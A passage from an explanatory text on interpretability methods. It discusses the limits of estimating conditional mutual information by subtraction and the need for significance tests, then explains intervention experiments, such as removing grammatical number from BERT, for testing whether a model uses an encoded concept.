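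Subtraction with classifier-based estimates was the most accurate method in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments. On linear problems it gave reasonable answers with 100 conditioning dimensions. On nonlinear problems all their estimators were close to the truth up to 20 dimensions and inaccurate beyond that. Errors can still accumulate in subtraction. If two estimates have independent standard errors of 0.05 nats, their difference has a standard error of about 0.07. The difference between two lower bounds is also not a bound. If the estimate of I(Z;B) falls short by 0.1 nats more than the other estimate, the difference overstates Z's information about C by 0.1 nats.

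A positive conditional estimate is not sufficient evidence of dependence without a significance test. In an experiment with 100 conditioning dimensions and 5,000 samples, 84% of the datasets with a positive estimate were truly dependent, and 86% of the dependent datasets had a positive estimate. Conditioning also corrects only for properties that the researcher has thought of and measured.

### Whether the model uses the concept

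None of these checks shows that a model uses the information. Showing that requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the concept in the representation and tests whether the output changes as expected. If a language model uses the grammatical number encoded in a layer, switching it from singular to plural should make "are" more probable than "is".

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* took this approach with BERT. It removed linearly encoded information about grammatical number from the model's vectors and tested whether BERT could still choose the right verb form. Performance fell, which is evidence that BERT relies on that encoding. A probe alone could not have provided this evidence.

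Any large change to a layer can damage the output, so the researcher should compare an intervention's effect with that of an equally large change in an unrelated direction. The intervention may also alter a property correlated with the concept being tested, in which case the effect can't be attributed to that concept alone.

A lack of effect is again harder to interpret. The removal may have missed a nonlinear copy of the concept, or the model may use a second copy instead. After ab is replaced with b, for instance, a later layer could still compute C and produce the same output.
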